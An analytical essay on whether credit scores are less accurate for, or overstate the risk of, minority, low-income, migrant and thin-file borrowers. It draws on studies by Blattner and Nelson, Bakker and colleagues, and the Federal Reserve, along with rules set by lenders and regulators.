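Emelianov and colleagues study selection with a fixed number of places rather than a fixed cut-off. They find that the noisier group gets more than its share if fewer than half of the candidates succeed, and less if more than half do. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) cites the opposite result when the decision-maker allows for the noise. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, also finds that a noisier group gets too many places when evaluators apply a fixed cut-off to raw scores.

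Taking signals at face value costs the lender money. Among applicants with a signal of +0.5, average creditworthiness is 0.4 in the first group but only 0.2 in the second, so the score is no longer calibrated. In Emelianov and colleagues' model, where the groups are equally good, requiring the decision-maker to select the same share of each group raises the average quality of the people selected.

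Real credit scores probably fall between the two kinds of lender. Fitting a score to repayment records does much of the discounting automatically, since a feature that predicts repayment poorly gets a small weight. But the model can adjust for a particular person only if something in the file shows that their data are less reliable. A model can learn to discount a thin file because it is easy to recognise. A small group sample is harder to adjust for, because if the usual features are noisier for a minority that the model can't identify, it will use weights that suit the majority. If the lender gave the less reliable group's signals a weight of 0.8 when their true reliability is 0.4, it would approve 34.6% of that group at the strict cut-off instead of 21.5%. The two kinds of scarce data could therefore push approvals in opposite directions.

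### What if the lender is wrong about the group?

Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, points out that the traditional models assume correct beliefs. If a lender believes that a group's mean is m when it is really μ, the group's average estimate becomes γμ + (1 − γ)m, where γ is the reliability of the data. If the true mean is 0 and the lender believes it is −0.5, the average estimate is −0.1 with a reliability of 0.8 and −0.3 with a reliability of 0.4. In this case, the group looks riskier as its data get worse, because the lender relies more on the mistaken belief.

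A mistaken belief about a group can also favour it. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, show that correcting such beliefs with better information helps a group that employers underrate and can lower the average pay of one they overrate. Better data on borrowers could likewise hurt a group whose risk lenders had underestimated.

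Aigner and Cain doubted that such mistakes would last, since competitors with more accurate beliefs would make more money. This argument is weaker in lending than in hiring if most lenders share the belief, because people they all refuse never get the chance to show that they would repay. Even with accurate beliefs, a lender will overstate a group's risk if it adds a margin for uncertainty, or if it shrinks uncertain estimates towards the average of a riskier group.

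## What turns uncertainty into a higher risk estimate?

Poor data can raise a group's average estimated risk only if something biases the errors upward. The lender may be mistaken about the group, or a lender or regulator may have chosen to be cautious. Sometimes the higher estimate is correct.

### Shrinkage towards the wrong population

A lender that knows little about an applicant has to rely on the average for people with similar files. Suppose 90% of thin files belong to young people, who default at a rate of 12%, and 10% belong to recent migrants, who default at 5%. If the lender can't tell them apart, it estimates everybody's risk at

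0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 5% = 11.3%

This is more than double the migrants' true rate. A lender with a cut-off of 8% would refuse all of them, although it would lend to a group that it knew defaulted at 5%. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) suggests that this mechanism explains why recent immigrants to the US repaid somewhat better than their scores implied.

The estimate of 11.3% is still correct for thin files as a whole, as the lender can confirm from its own records. It is 6.3 points too high for the migrants and 0.7 points too low for the young people. These errors cancel because there are nine young people for every migrant. This kind of shrinkage can't overstate the risk of everyone in the pool, because an overestimate for one group must be offset by an underestimate for another.

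A group that defaults more often than the rest of the pool therefore benefits. If the migrants in the example defaulted at 20% instead of 5%, the pooled estimate would be 12.8%, which understates their risk by 7.2 points. To predict the direction of the error, one has to know both that a group has thin files and how often its members default compared with other people whose files look the same.

The pull toward the pool's average weakens as files get more informative. The formula for a lender with a mistaken belief about a group applies roughly here, with the pool's average as the mistaken belief. The migrants' average estimate would be about 8.8% at a reliability of 0.4 and 6.3% at 0.8.

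Collecting more thin files in the same proportions would leave the pooled estimate at 11.3%. The lender needs a feature that separates the groups. Suppose 60% of the migrants, but only 5% of the young people, took out a car loan as their first account. Among 1,000 thin files, 60 migrants and 45 young people have this feature, and their average risk is 8.0%. The other 40 migrants are pooled with 855 young people at an average risk of 11.7%, so their estimated risk is slightly higher than before. Developers would find it difficult to discover this feature with few migrants in the training data.

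The model in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) assumes that the score equals the expected outcome given the data, and that it remains the best estimate even for a decision-maker who can see each person's group. That requires calibration, which fails in the example because the young people and migrants have the same score, but the young people default at 12% and the migrants at 5%.

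### Rules about missing history

Scoring companies and lenders also have explicit rules for people with little history. A FICO score requires an account at least six months old and an account that a lender has reported to the bureau within the past six months, according to myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?*. A single account can meet both conditions. VantageScore 4.0 can score someone with one month of history, according to VantageScore (2025). FICO 10T, the newest FICO model, keeps FICO's existing minimum.

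FICO defends its minimum data requirement by arguing that sparse or outdated files predict repayment poorly, and that many of the people it excludes would get low scores anyway. It counts about 2.5 million people whose history is too short and 16.2 million whose files are outdated. Of the second group, 7.4 million mostly repaid well and then stopped using credit, and their median age is 73. The other 8.8 million lost access to credit, often after financial trouble, and FICO estimates that 94% of them would score 620 or below.

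According to Equifax's product sheet *VantageScore 4.0*, the model scores about 30 million people whom conventional models don't, and 7.6 million of them reach 620 or more. Both companies have a commercial interest in these figures, and they count different populations. Even so, about three-quarters of the people VantageScore adds fall below 620, and many of the rest may resemble FICO's 73-year-olds, who seldom apply for loans. The low scores don't necessarily overestimate risk, since many of these files contain missed payments. FICO's argument is weakest for the 2.5 million newcomers, whom its 94% estimate doesn't cover.

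People with a short credit history who do get a score usually lose points for it. According to myFICO's *What's in my FICO® Scores?*, length of history accounts for 15% of a typical FICO score and the mix of account types for another 10%, although the weights differ for people who are new to credit. VantageScore (2025) gives "depth of credit", which combines the age and type of accounts, a weight of 20% in its model. Having both a credit card and a fixed-instalment loan earns more points than having only one.

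On the invented scale used for Ana's score, losing 40 points for a short history might take an applicant from 700 to 660 and raise the estimated risk from 4.8% to 9.1%. If people with short but otherwise similar files do default at 9.1%, the higher estimate is correct. The Federal Reserve Board tested whether length of history predicts default only because it stands in for age, by re-estimating its own scoring model within a single age group so that age differences could not affect the weights. Length of history still predicted default, and the scores of young people and recent immigrants fell. By that test, the original model had penalised short histories too little. But a weight that is right for an age group as a whole could still be wrong for migrants, whose short US history may follow decades of borrowing elsewhere.

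Developers can also introduce an error when they code missing values. Suppose a model adds 10 points for each year of history, and people with no history default as often as otherwise similar people with five years. If the developers enter the missing history as zero years, people with no history score 50 points lower than those similar people despite posing the same risk. The developers could instead give "no history" its own category and estimate a separate weight for it, but this requires repayment records for people with no history, which a lender that refuses all such applicants won't have.

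Automatic refusal is a policy about whom to assess, and it can cost the lender profit. On a loan with the same profit and loss as Ana's ($1,000 and $6,000), the lender would make an average of $209 on each applicant with an 11.3% risk of default, and $650 on each of the migrants who default at 5%. Refusing them all makes commercial sense only if assessing and processing each application costs more than the loan would earn, or if the lender expects the unscored applicants to be much riskier than this.

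A lender can also accept people without a score but charge them as if their score were bad. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from US lenders, does this with its upfront fees, which depend on the borrower's score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) puts loans without any credit score in the lowest score band. For a buyer who borrows 80% of the price for more than 15 years, the fee in that band is 2.75% of the loan, compared with 0.375% in the top band. On a $300,000 loan, that is $8,250 instead of $1,125. An unscored buyer who is as safe as someone with a FICO score of 710 pays twice the fee that person would.

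However, Fannie Mae waives these fees for first-time buyers who earn no more than the area's median income, or 120% of it in expensive areas, and for its HomeReady loans. They therefore fall mainly on better-paid people without a score, such as a recently arrived migrant engineer.

Fannie Mae allows lenders to accept borrowers without credit scores. If a person assesses the application, the lender can use other payment records, such as rent. In that case, Fannie Mae's *Eligibility Requirements for Loans with Nontraditional Credit* (2025) caps debt payments at 36% of income and requires savings worth 12 months of housing costs if no borrower can document past housing payments. Fannie Mae's automated system is more lenient and applies the standard rules if any borrower has at least one account on file. That system analyses the credit report directly and has no minimum score, according to Fannie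 Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026).

The choice of scoring model can now change how a lender treats the same person. Fannie Mae (2026) opened VantageScore 4.0 to all its approved lenders in September 2026, as an alternative to the older FICO scores. Someone with four months of credit history has no FICO score and would pay the 2.75% fee, but with a VantageScore of 700 they would pay 1.75%. A low VantageScore could hurt the same person, because a lender that can obtain a score cannot use rent records instead, and manually assessed applications generally need a score of at least 620. According to VantageScore's own figures, reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026), its share of newly securitised mortgages rose from 5% in September to over 20% in October. The regulator aims for full adoption of FICO 10T by September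 2028.

### Lenders who dislike uncertainty

A lender may estimate someone's risk accurately and still want compensation for being unsure of it. Aigner and Cain made this argument about employers to explain why two equally able groups might receive different average pay. Onuchic explains that noisier information lowers a group's average pay in Aigner and Cain's model only if pay isn't a linear function of expected ability. An employer's aversion to risk is one reason it might not be.

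Fang and Moro give the formula. The employer's satisfaction rises with ability q but flattens out, following a − b × e^(−cq), where c measures the dislike of risk. If the employer's uncertainty about q follows a normal distribution, an applicant is worth as much as someone whose ability is known to be

estimate − (c/2) × (1 − γ)σ²

Here (1 − γ)σ² is the variance in ability that remains after the employer has seen the signal. If two groups have the same average ability, and σ and c are both 1, the penalty is 0.1 in a group whose signals have a reliability of 0.8 and 0.3 in a group whose signals have a reliability of 0.4. The penalty is the same for everyone in a group, however good their signal is.

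For a lender that works this way, the penalty has the same effect as a stricter cut-off for the group with worse data.

| Applicants approved | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off (+0.5), no penalty | 28.8% | 21.5% |
| Strict cut-off, with penalty | 25.1% | 10.3% |
| Lenient cut-off (−0.5), no penalty | 71.2% | 78.5% |
| Lenient cut-off, with penalty | 67.3% | 62.4% |

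At the strict cut-off, the penalty halves approvals in the noisier group. At the lenient cut-off, noise increases the group's approvals under a neutral lender, but the penalty reverses this effect, so noise reduces them in both markets.

The model applies less neatly to loans, because a borrower either defaults or doesn't. If the estimated risk is 9%, the variance of the outcome is the same whether the lender knows the risk is exactly 9% or thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is 3% and a one-third chance that it is 21%. So for a single loan that pays a fixed sum on repayment and loses a fixed sum on default, a lender's dislike of variance is no reason to prefer the borrower it knows more about.

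When a lender makes many loans, the effect of uncertainty depends on whether its errors are shared across borrowers. Suppose it makes 1,000 loans with an average default risk of 9%. If the uncertainty comes from thin credit files, some borrowers will be safer than they look and others riskier, and these differences mostly average out. The standard deviation of the default rate is then about 0.9 percentage points. But if the lender has only a small sample of the group and thinks the whole group's default rate is equally likely to be 6% or 12%, the standard deviation is about 3.1 points, and making more loans to the same group will hardly reduce it.

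Risk aversion is therefore a better reason for caution about small group samples than about thin files. Even then, a large lender faces little risk. If the group accounts for 2% of its lending, a 3-point error in the group's default rate changes the rate for the whole loan book by only 0.06 points. The same error would matter more to a small lender that specialises in serving the group.

Aigner and Cain concluded that statistical theories were unlikely to explain much of the discrimination in labour markets under standard assumptions about competition. In lending, a less cautious rival could take the customers whom a cautious lender overcharges. In any case, a penalty for risk reflects the lender's preference and is not evidence that borrowers will default more often. A lender that records the penalty as a higher probability of default will overestimate that probability.

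### Margins that regulators require

EU law requires some of this caution. Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. Some have permission to use their own estimates of default risk to calculate how much capital they need. Article 179 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to add a margin of conservatism that reflects the likely error in their estimates. The margin must be larger where the data or methods are less satisfactory. Under European Banking Authority guidelines (2017), a bank first adjusts its best estimate for any known bias, then adds a margin for the uncertainty that remains, including sampling error.

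A lender can set the margin for sampling error by using the upper end of a confidence interval. In the earlier example of 500 borrowers with a default rate of 8%, a one-sided 95% upper bound is 8% + 1.645 × 1.2%, or about 10%. With 50,000 borrowers and the same default rate, the bound is 8.2%, so the smaller sample alone raises the estimate by 1.8 percentage points.

A standard error is no help if nobody in the sample has defaulted, because the formula then gives zero. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed using an upper bound directly. If each borrower independently defaults with probability p, the chance of seeing no defaults among n borrowers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

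p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 100 borrowers defaults, the highest default rate that would still leave a 5% chance of that result is about 3.0%. For 1,000 borrowers with no defaults, it is about 0.3%. A bank may adopt this upper bound as its risk estimate, but the true rate could be far lower.

Pluto and Tasche also let a bank borrow information from riskier customers. Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers in its safest grade, 400 in the middle grade and 300 in the riskiest, and none has defaulted. On their own, the 100 safest borrowers would get an upper bound of 3.0%. But if the bank trusts its ranking, the safest grade can't be riskier than the other two, so all 800 clean records count as evidence about it and the bound falls to 0.37%. The riskiest grade has only its own 300 records to rely on and gets 1.0%. (These figures assume independent defaults. The paper also covers defaults that tend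 to happen together, for which the bounds are higher.)

These margins apply to portfolios or grades of borrowers and affect individual applicants only indirectly. Suppose a margin means that a bank must fund an extra 2% of each loan with shareholders' money, which costs 10 percentage points a year more than deposits. Covering the extra cost would add 0.2 percentage points to the loan's annual interest rate. The margin might also affect approvals, since banks are expected under EU rules to use their internal ratings in everyday lending. However, Article 179 allows a bank to use different estimates for its own purposes if the difference is reasonable and documented.

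The margin added for uncertainty also depends on how a bank groups its customers. If 500 migrants have their own portfolio, the upper-bound method adds about 2 points to their estimated risk. If they are part of a portfolio of 50,000, it adds only 0.2 points, but their estimate depends mostly on how other people repay. A separate model might remove the error caused by shrinking their estimate towards the wrong population, but add a larger margin for caution.

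### The curve between log odds and probability

Scores are built on log odds, and the conversion to probability isn't linear. A borrower whose log odds of default are −3 has a risk of 4.7%. If the log odds rise by 1, the risk goes up by 7.2 points to 11.9%, but if they fall by 1, it goes down by only 2.9 points to 1.8%. If the borrower is equally likely to be at either of these values, the expected risk is about 6.9%, well above the central 4.7%. The result is almost the same if the log odds follow a normal distribution with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.

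On the invented scale, this is like a score of 700 with a standard deviation of 58 points, and the expected risk of 6.9% corresponds to a score of about 677. Uncertainty raises the estimate when the central risk is below 50%, as it is for nearly all borrowers a lender would consider, and lowers it above 50%, where the curve bends the other way.

The higher figure is the right one. If 1,000 people have identical files, but half have a default risk of 11.9% and half have a risk of 1.8%, about 60 people in the first half and 9 in the second will default, for a total of 69. A lender that can't tell the halves apart should estimate everyone's risk at 6.9%, which is the group's true default rate. Using the central estimate of 4.7% would understate the group's risk.

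An ordinary logit model makes this adjustment automatically. If the model has an unpenalised constant term, fitting makes the average predicted probability equal the default rate in the training data. The same holds for any subgroup with its own yes-or-no variable in the model, such as people with only one account. If a lender then raises those people's estimates again because their files are thin, it counts the uncertainty twice. For a group without its own variable, the average estimate can differ from the default rate, which is how the migrants who default at 5% could end up with an estimate of 11.3%.

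When the sample from a group is small, the same uncertainty applies to everyone in the group. If the lender thinks the whole group's risk is equally likely to be 1.8% or 11.9%, its best estimate before lending to anyone is still 6.9%. The group's actual default rate will be one or the other, so the estimate will be about 5 points too high or too low, though across many such groups the estimates would be right on average.

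## Are credit scores less accurate for marginalised groups, and is thin data the reason?

Credit scores rank minority and low-income mortgage applicants in the US less accurately than they rank other applicants. Thin files explain some of this, but past defaults seem to explain more, and part of the gap may not come from noise. The main evidence is the Blattner and Nelson study discussed earlier.

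### Testing a score on people whom lenders refused

Blattner and Nelson linked 2009 to 2017 TransUnion credit files for 50 million anonymised consumers to a marketing database and property records. They treated an enquiry from a mortgage lender as an application, and counted the applicant as refused if no new mortgage appeared over the next three quarters. This gave them about 20 million approved and 27 million refused applications, though some applicants counted as refused may have decided not to buy.

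They inferred race and ethnicity from each person's name and address, and grouped all minorities together. Their low-income group is the bottom quarter of the sample by the bureau's estimate of income. They tested each person's VantageScore 3.0 from when that person applied.

Blattner and Nelson judged all applicants by whether they fell 90 days behind on other debts (credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans) within two years. In their paper, the correlation between falling behind on these debts and falling behind on a mortgage is only about 0.35, though an article by Stanford HAI, the university's artificial intelligence institute, says the two correlate "very closely". Among approved applicants, 42% of those who fell behind on another loan also fell behind on their mortgage, compared with 4% of the rest. But two-thirds of those who fell behind on their mortgage did not fall behind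 on another loan.

VantageScore is designed to predict serious delinquency on any account, not just mortgages, so this matters less than it might seem. A more serious problem is that the test leaves out the 9% of refused applicants who had no open credit account during those two years. This group probably includes many of the people with the least data.

### How large is the accuracy gap?

| | Non-minority | Minority | Higher income | Low income |
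|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all applicants | 0.863 | 0.805 | 0.868 | 0.787 |
| R², all applicants | 0.790 | 0.652 | 0.951 | 0.803 |
| AUC, approved applicants, self-reported race and income | 0.789 | 0.764 | 0.842 | 0.746 |

The AUC is 7% lower for minority applicants and 9% lower for low-income applicants. These percentages understate the gap because random guessing gets an AUC of 0.5. The score ranks a random defaulter above a random repayer about 14% of the time for non-minority applicants and 20% for minority applicants. The rates are about 13% for higher-income applicants and 21% for low-income applicants.

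To get the R² figures, Blattner and Nelson grouped applicants by score, calculated the log odds of default at each score, and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in those log odds that the line accounts for. It is 18% lower for minority applicants and 16% lower for low-income applicants. The gaps barely changed when the groups were equally large, so they aren't caused by having fewer minority applicants in the test.

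The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the minority gap. It uses the race and income that borrowers reported on their mortgage applications, which Blattner and Nelson could match only for approved loans. Here the minority gap shrinks to 3%, while the low-income gap grows to 11%. The researchers expected smaller gaps in this row, because accuracy differs less between groups once lenders have screened out the riskiest applicants. That may fully explain the smaller minority gap, but guessing race from names and addresses could also have inflated the original figure, because people classed as minority this way are more likely to live in mostly minority neighbourhoods, which are often poorer.

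Using a single minority category could have the opposite effect. Bakker and colleagues found that in 2020 the average VantageScore 4.0 was 746 for Asian Americans and 621 for Black Americans. If default rates differ in the same direction, ranking Asian applicants above Black ones raises the AUC for the combined category, even if the score ranks people poorly within each group. The AUC for Black applicants alone could therefore be lower than 0.805.

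### Three sources of error

Blattner and Nelson define the error in a score as the difference between the estimated risk and the person's true risk. They split it into three parts:

error = approximation error + data error + irreducible error

The error in an applicant's estimated risk has three parts. Approximation error is the change in the estimate from replacing one model fitted to everybody's existing credit files with the best possible model for the applicant's own group, still using the same files. Data error is the further change from giving that model better data, such as a longer credit history or bank-account records. Irreducible error is the remaining difference from the true risk.

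Having few members of a group in the sample causes approximation error, and thin credit files cause data error. The two need different remedies, so it matters which is larger. Blattner and Nelson found that approximation error contributes very little to the gap in accuracy between groups, since using separate models or reweighting the training data did little to narrow it. The remaining explanations are the contents of the files and the difficulty of predicting default at all.

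### Thin files or past defaults?

Minority applicants are about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and the score performs much worse on these files. But they are also more likely to have a past default of 90 days or more, and the score performs worse for people with such a default too, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.82 for people with none.

Blattner and Nelson grouped applicants by nine types of credit file to separate these effects from the rest of the gap. They called a file thin if the person had held fewer than nine accounts in their lifetime or had less than ten years of credit history.

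| Type of file | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Share of non-minority | Share of minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, no past default | 0.827 | 0.752 | 15% | 14% |
| Thin, mild default | 0.752 | 0.726 | 4% | 5% |
| Thin, severe default | 0.688 | 0.665 | 11% | 24% |
| Thick without mortgage, no past default | 0.837 | 0.788 | 10% | 6% |
| Thick without mortgage, mild default | 0.744 | 0.715 | 4% | 4% |
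| Thick without mortgage, severe default | 0.709 | 0.705 | 11% | 17% |
| Thick with mortgage, no past default | 0.820 | 0.792 | 25% | 11% |
| Thick with mortgage, mild default | 0.764 | 0.727 | 10% | 6% |
| Thick with mortgage, severe default | 0.756 | 0.738 | 10% | 12% |

Averaged over the nine types of file, the AUC is 0.779 for non-minority applicants and 0.725 for minority applicants, a gap of 0.054. Even if the score were equally accurate for both groups within each type, a gap of 0.025 (46% of the total) would remain, because more of the minority applicants have the types of file for which the score is less accurate. For low-income applicants, the published share is 53%. That may be slightly too high, since the two parts of the low-income gap add up to 0.070, while the gap itself is 0.066.

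In the table, the score is about as accurate for thin files as for thick ones among non-minority applicants with no past default. The large drop in accuracy comes with severe default, which 53% of minority applicants and 32% of others have on file. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that thin files cause about half of the accuracy gap, though people often cite this result as evidence for it.

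By a rough recalculation from the table, default history accounts for 70% to 85% of the composition effect, and thin files and missing mortgages account for the rest. The range depends on which factor is equalised first. Giving minority applicants the same default histories as everyone else would remove 85% of the effect, while starting with file thickness and mortgages would remove 30%. Thin files and missing mortgages therefore explain only about a tenth of the whole minority gap. They matter more for low-income applicants, 70% of whom have thin files, compared with 33% of higher-income applicants.

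This probably understates the effect of thin files, because the categories are broad enough that files with one account and files with eight both count as thin. If minority applicants' thin files tend to be thinner than other applicants', the effect will show up as a lower AUC within the thin category instead of as a difference in composition. That would fit the first row of the table, which has the largest gap, at 0.075.

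Even so, a past default is data, so the lender knows more about such a person than about someone whose file is nearly empty. But the lender lacks a good way to tell which past defaulters will default again.

### Why is there a gap among people who never defaulted?

The other half of the minority gap exists among people with the same type of file. Nearly two-thirds of that half comes from people with no past default, which means the score is worse at predicting a first default for minority applicants than for others.

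One possible explanation is that credit files leave out debts that matter more for some groups. In their May 2021 draft, Blattner and Nelson suggested that differences in how defaults are reported might be partly responsible. By June they had added payday-loan records, but these didn't narrow the accuracy gap. They couldn't rule out that other missing data, such as bank-account cash flow, would help.

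Blattner and Nelson favour the explanation that the error is irreducible and caused by unforeseeable income shocks. As evidence, they show that minority and low-income applicants with clean files are more likely than others to default later, while those with past defaults are not. This is weak support, because a higher default rate doesn't make default harder to predict. If everyone in a group had twice the risk, a good score could still rank them well.

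Two other findings count against the income explanation. Bakker and colleagues estimate that differences in income, including how much it fluctuates, explain at most 19% of the gaps in delinquency between racial groups, social classes and home towns. This result concerns how often people fall behind, not how predictable it is, but it suggests that income shocks play a smaller role than one might expect. And in Blattner and Nelson's data, there is almost no gap in accuracy among applicants with thick, clean files that include a mortgage, with an AUC of 0.815 for low-income applicants and 0.813 for higher-income ones. If low income made default inherently harder to predict, one would expect some gap here too. However, only 3% of low-income applicants have such a file, and they may have unusually steady incomes.

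### Are the groups' risks just more alike?

The earlier caution about comparing AUCs between thin and thick files also applies to comparing them between groups of people, because people are easier to rank when their true risks are far apart.

Suppose a lender knows everyone's risk of default exactly. In one group, half the people have a 2% risk and half have a 20% risk. In another, half have an 8% risk and half have a 14% risk. Both groups have an 11% default rate, but the AUC is 0.73 in the first and 0.58 in the second. Better data would not raise the second group's AUC, so a lower AUC does not by itself show that a group's data are poor.

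The same problem may explain some of the effect of past defaults. Nearly everyone with a recent severe default is fairly risky, so there is less variation in risk for a score to detect.

Blattner and Nelson have other evidence of noise, but most of it has the same weakness. They show that the log odds of default change less with each point of the score for minority and low-income applicants. Noise flattens this slope by multiplying it by the score's reliability, but reliability also falls when applicants' true risks are more alike. With a noise variance of 0.25, reliability is 0.8 if true creditworthiness has a variance of 1, and 0.5 if that variance is 0.25. A group's slope can therefore be flatter even if its scores are no noisier.

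They also ran simulations in which two groups had identical distributions of risk but one had a noisier score. The AUC was 0.575 in one group and 0.542 in the other. This shows that noise can produce a gap in AUC, but not that noise caused the gap in the real data.

Their model of mortgage lending comes closer to an answer because it estimates the spread of true risk separately from the noise in the score. The estimates below are in log odds.

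| | Non-minority | Minority | Higher income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true risk | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 0.71 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Implied reliability of the score | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, and their risks are somewhat more alike. For low-income applicants, the noise is only 1.2 times as large, but their risks are much more alike. The model implies accuracy gaps of 5% for minority applicants and 10% for low-income applicants, close to the measured gaps. A rough calculation from these estimates suggests that extra noise causes about half of the minority gap but only about a twentieth of the low-income gap.

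So the objection seems to be largely right about income and half right about race. If so, adding data to low-income applicants' files might make their scores more accurate without raising their AUC to that of richer applicants. The reliabilities are much closer together than the 0.8 and 0.4 in the earlier invented example, so noise could affect approvals less than in that example. All this depends on a model that assumes normal distributions, and Blattner and Nelson advise more caution about its low-income estimates, which rest on weaker data.

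A more direct test is to give a model better information, or a better method, and see how much its predictions improve for the same people. Their true risks haven't changed, so any rise in AUC means the old score was noisy. Blattner and Nelson's best machine-learning model raised the AUC from the commercial score's 0.774 to 0.840 for minority applicants in their test sample, and from 0.829 to 0.887 for others. The commercial score was therefore noisy for both groups, but the improvements are nearly the same size, so most of the gap in accuracy between the groups must come from something the model couldn't extract from existing files, or from differences in the spread of risk.

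### Later evidence from the US

In the abstract of a 2022 revision, hosted by Chicago Booth, Blattner and Nelson report that scores make more errors of both kinds for disadvantaged groups: more people who are predicted to repay don't, and more people who are predicted not to repay would have. They attribute this to noise and say that reducing the disparity requires dealing with sparse credit files. The 2021 figures support only part of this, because much of the composition effect comes from past defaults. Both kinds of error can also become more common without extra noise, if more of a group's members have risks close to the cut-off.

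Bakker and colleagues cite a 2024 version, which they say shows that thin files lump minority borrowers who repay reliably together with riskier people. The same kind of pooling occurs in the earlier example of migrants and young people. Thin files can do harm in this way even if they explain little of the overall gap in AUC.

However, Bakker and colleagues' own data cast doubt on the idea that Black Americans have much thinner files, since Black 30-year-olds have almost as many accounts as white ones. The researchers also find that late payments explain about 65% of the gap in average scores between Black and white Americans, while the type and age of people's first accounts explain almost none of it. This finding concerns average scores, not accuracy, but it also suggests that the groups' files differ more in what they record than in how much.

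The two studies may be compatible. Groups with similar averages can still have different numbers of people with only one or two accounts. Blattner and Nelson's minority category also includes Hispanic and Asian applicants, some of whom will be recent migrants, whereas the linked census data exclude most people who migrated recently. Mortgage applicants also aren't typical of the population. Neither study directly tests whether thinner files make scores less accurate for Black borrowers.

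### Women, migrants and borrowers outside the US

We can't infer from the US results how accurate scores are for women in India, lower castes, rural borrowers or migrants in Europe, because the credit files, lenders and reasons for default differ. The Indian figures given earlier show how many women borrow, but not how well scores predict whether they will repay. Even in the US, Bakker and colleagues' finding that men and women have almost identical average scores doesn't show whether the scores are equally accurate for both.

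Researchers who study gender and credit scoring often use German Credit, the small public dataset described earlier. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) uses its 1,000 loans, of which 310 went to women. Women defaulted on 35% of their loans and men on 28%, and the women were on average younger, had been employed for less time and were less likely to own a home. These differences make the dataset useful for demonstrating a fairness test, but it is too small to measure a difference in accuracy. Because only 109 of the women defaulted, the 95% interval for the difference in AUC would be roughly ±0.07 if the AUC were about 0.75 for both sexes. That is wider than the gap Blattner and Nelson found for minority applicants.

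With 10,000 loans in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about ±0.02, enough to detect a gap of that size. Many lenders have that many customers. To run the test, they would also need to know which customers belong to the group and find records of how the people they refused later repaid other debts.

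## Do credit scores overstate the risk of marginalised groups?

In the US, credit scores overstate the average risk of recent immigrants and understate that of Black borrowers and people from poor families. Yet Black people who go on to repay have lower scores than white people who do. Both findings can be true because the first comes from a calibration test, which compares how often people with the same score default, and the second comes from a balance test, which compares the scores of people who repay.

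### The Federal Reserve's calibration test

US lenders generally may not record an applicant's race except for mortgages, so for a long time hardly anyone could check how credit scores performed for different races. Congress therefore ordered the Federal Reserve Board to conduct a study, which the Board published in 2007. The Board took a random sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit files from June 2003, added each person's race, sex and birthplace from Social Security records, and looked at the files again 18 months later. For each score, it calculated the share of people who had fallen 90 days behind on an account or acquired a new collection or public record. It then compared each group's share with the average for everyone with the same score.

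Black borrowers did worse than their scores predicted. TransUnion's own score predicted that 60.3% of them would have one of these problems, and 65.9% did. For newly opened accounts, it predicted 18.3%, and the actual rate was 21.7%. Single people and residents of low-income neighbourhoods also did worse than predicted. Controlling for age, sex, marital status, and neighbourhood income and scores only reduced the gap for Black borrowers from 5.6 percentage points to 4.7.

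Recent immigrants did better than their scores predicted. Their rate of problems was 5% below the prediction on the broad measure, and more than 25% below it on a stricter measure covering only new loans. If their scores predicted that 4% of new loans would go bad, for example, fewer than 3% did. About 30% of the recent immigrants were Asian, and Asian borrowers also did better than predicted, but the result for immigrants held when the Board allowed for other demographic differences. The pattern may not be unique to the US, since Bakker and colleagues cite Dobbie and others (2021), who found lending bias against immigrants in the UK.

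The likely cause is that immigrants' short files resemble those of young people, who repay less reliably. The Board's scores run from 0 to 100 and give a person's rank in the population. Among people with the same broad type of file, shorter credit histories lowered recent immigrants' scores by 12.4 points relative to those of people born in the US, and their better payment records offset only about half of that. When the Board removed the average age of accounts from its model for people with clean files, the gap between the two groups fell from 14.6 to 7.6 points.

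For people under 30, the result depended on what counted as default. They did worse than TransUnion's score predicted, but on some measures they did better than the original VantageScore predicted. VantageScore's developers trained it to predict the share of a person's accounts that would go bad, not whether any of them would. If every account has a 5% chance of going bad, independently of the others, someone with one account has a 5% chance of at least one bad account and someone with ten has about a 40% chance, but the expected share is 5% for both. A score that predicts the share therefore rates people with thin files as relatively riskier than a score that predicts whether any account will go bad. VantageScore was about right for young people on the measure it was meant to predict.

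The Board also tested whether the racial mix of the training data mattered by re-estimating its scoring model using only white borrowers, the most extreme case of scarce data on other groups. Black people's average score changed by 0.1 points, and the new model understated their risk by almost exactly as much as the old one. Black borrowers' files still had some influence on the new model, because the Board had chosen its features using everybody's files. But the result suggests that a shortage of Black borrowers in the training data explains very little of the error.

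### What happened to people with a score of 650

Bakker and colleagues have far more data, with linked credit, census and tax records for over 25 million people. Their main calibration test takes people born between 1978 and 1985 and compares each person's VantageScore 4.0 in 2016 with whether they fell 90 days behind on any debt over the next four years.

| People with a score of 650 | Fell 90 days behind within four years |
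|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 51% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |
| Parents in the poorest fifth | 54% |
| Parents in the richest fifth | 43% |

These rates are high partly because a single phone bill in collection is enough to count, so they don't mean that 61% of Black borrowers with a score of 650 would default on a new car loan. The difference between the groups is what matters for calibration, and Black borrowers had the highest rate at every score. The difference was even larger in relative terms among people with no late payments on file in 2016.

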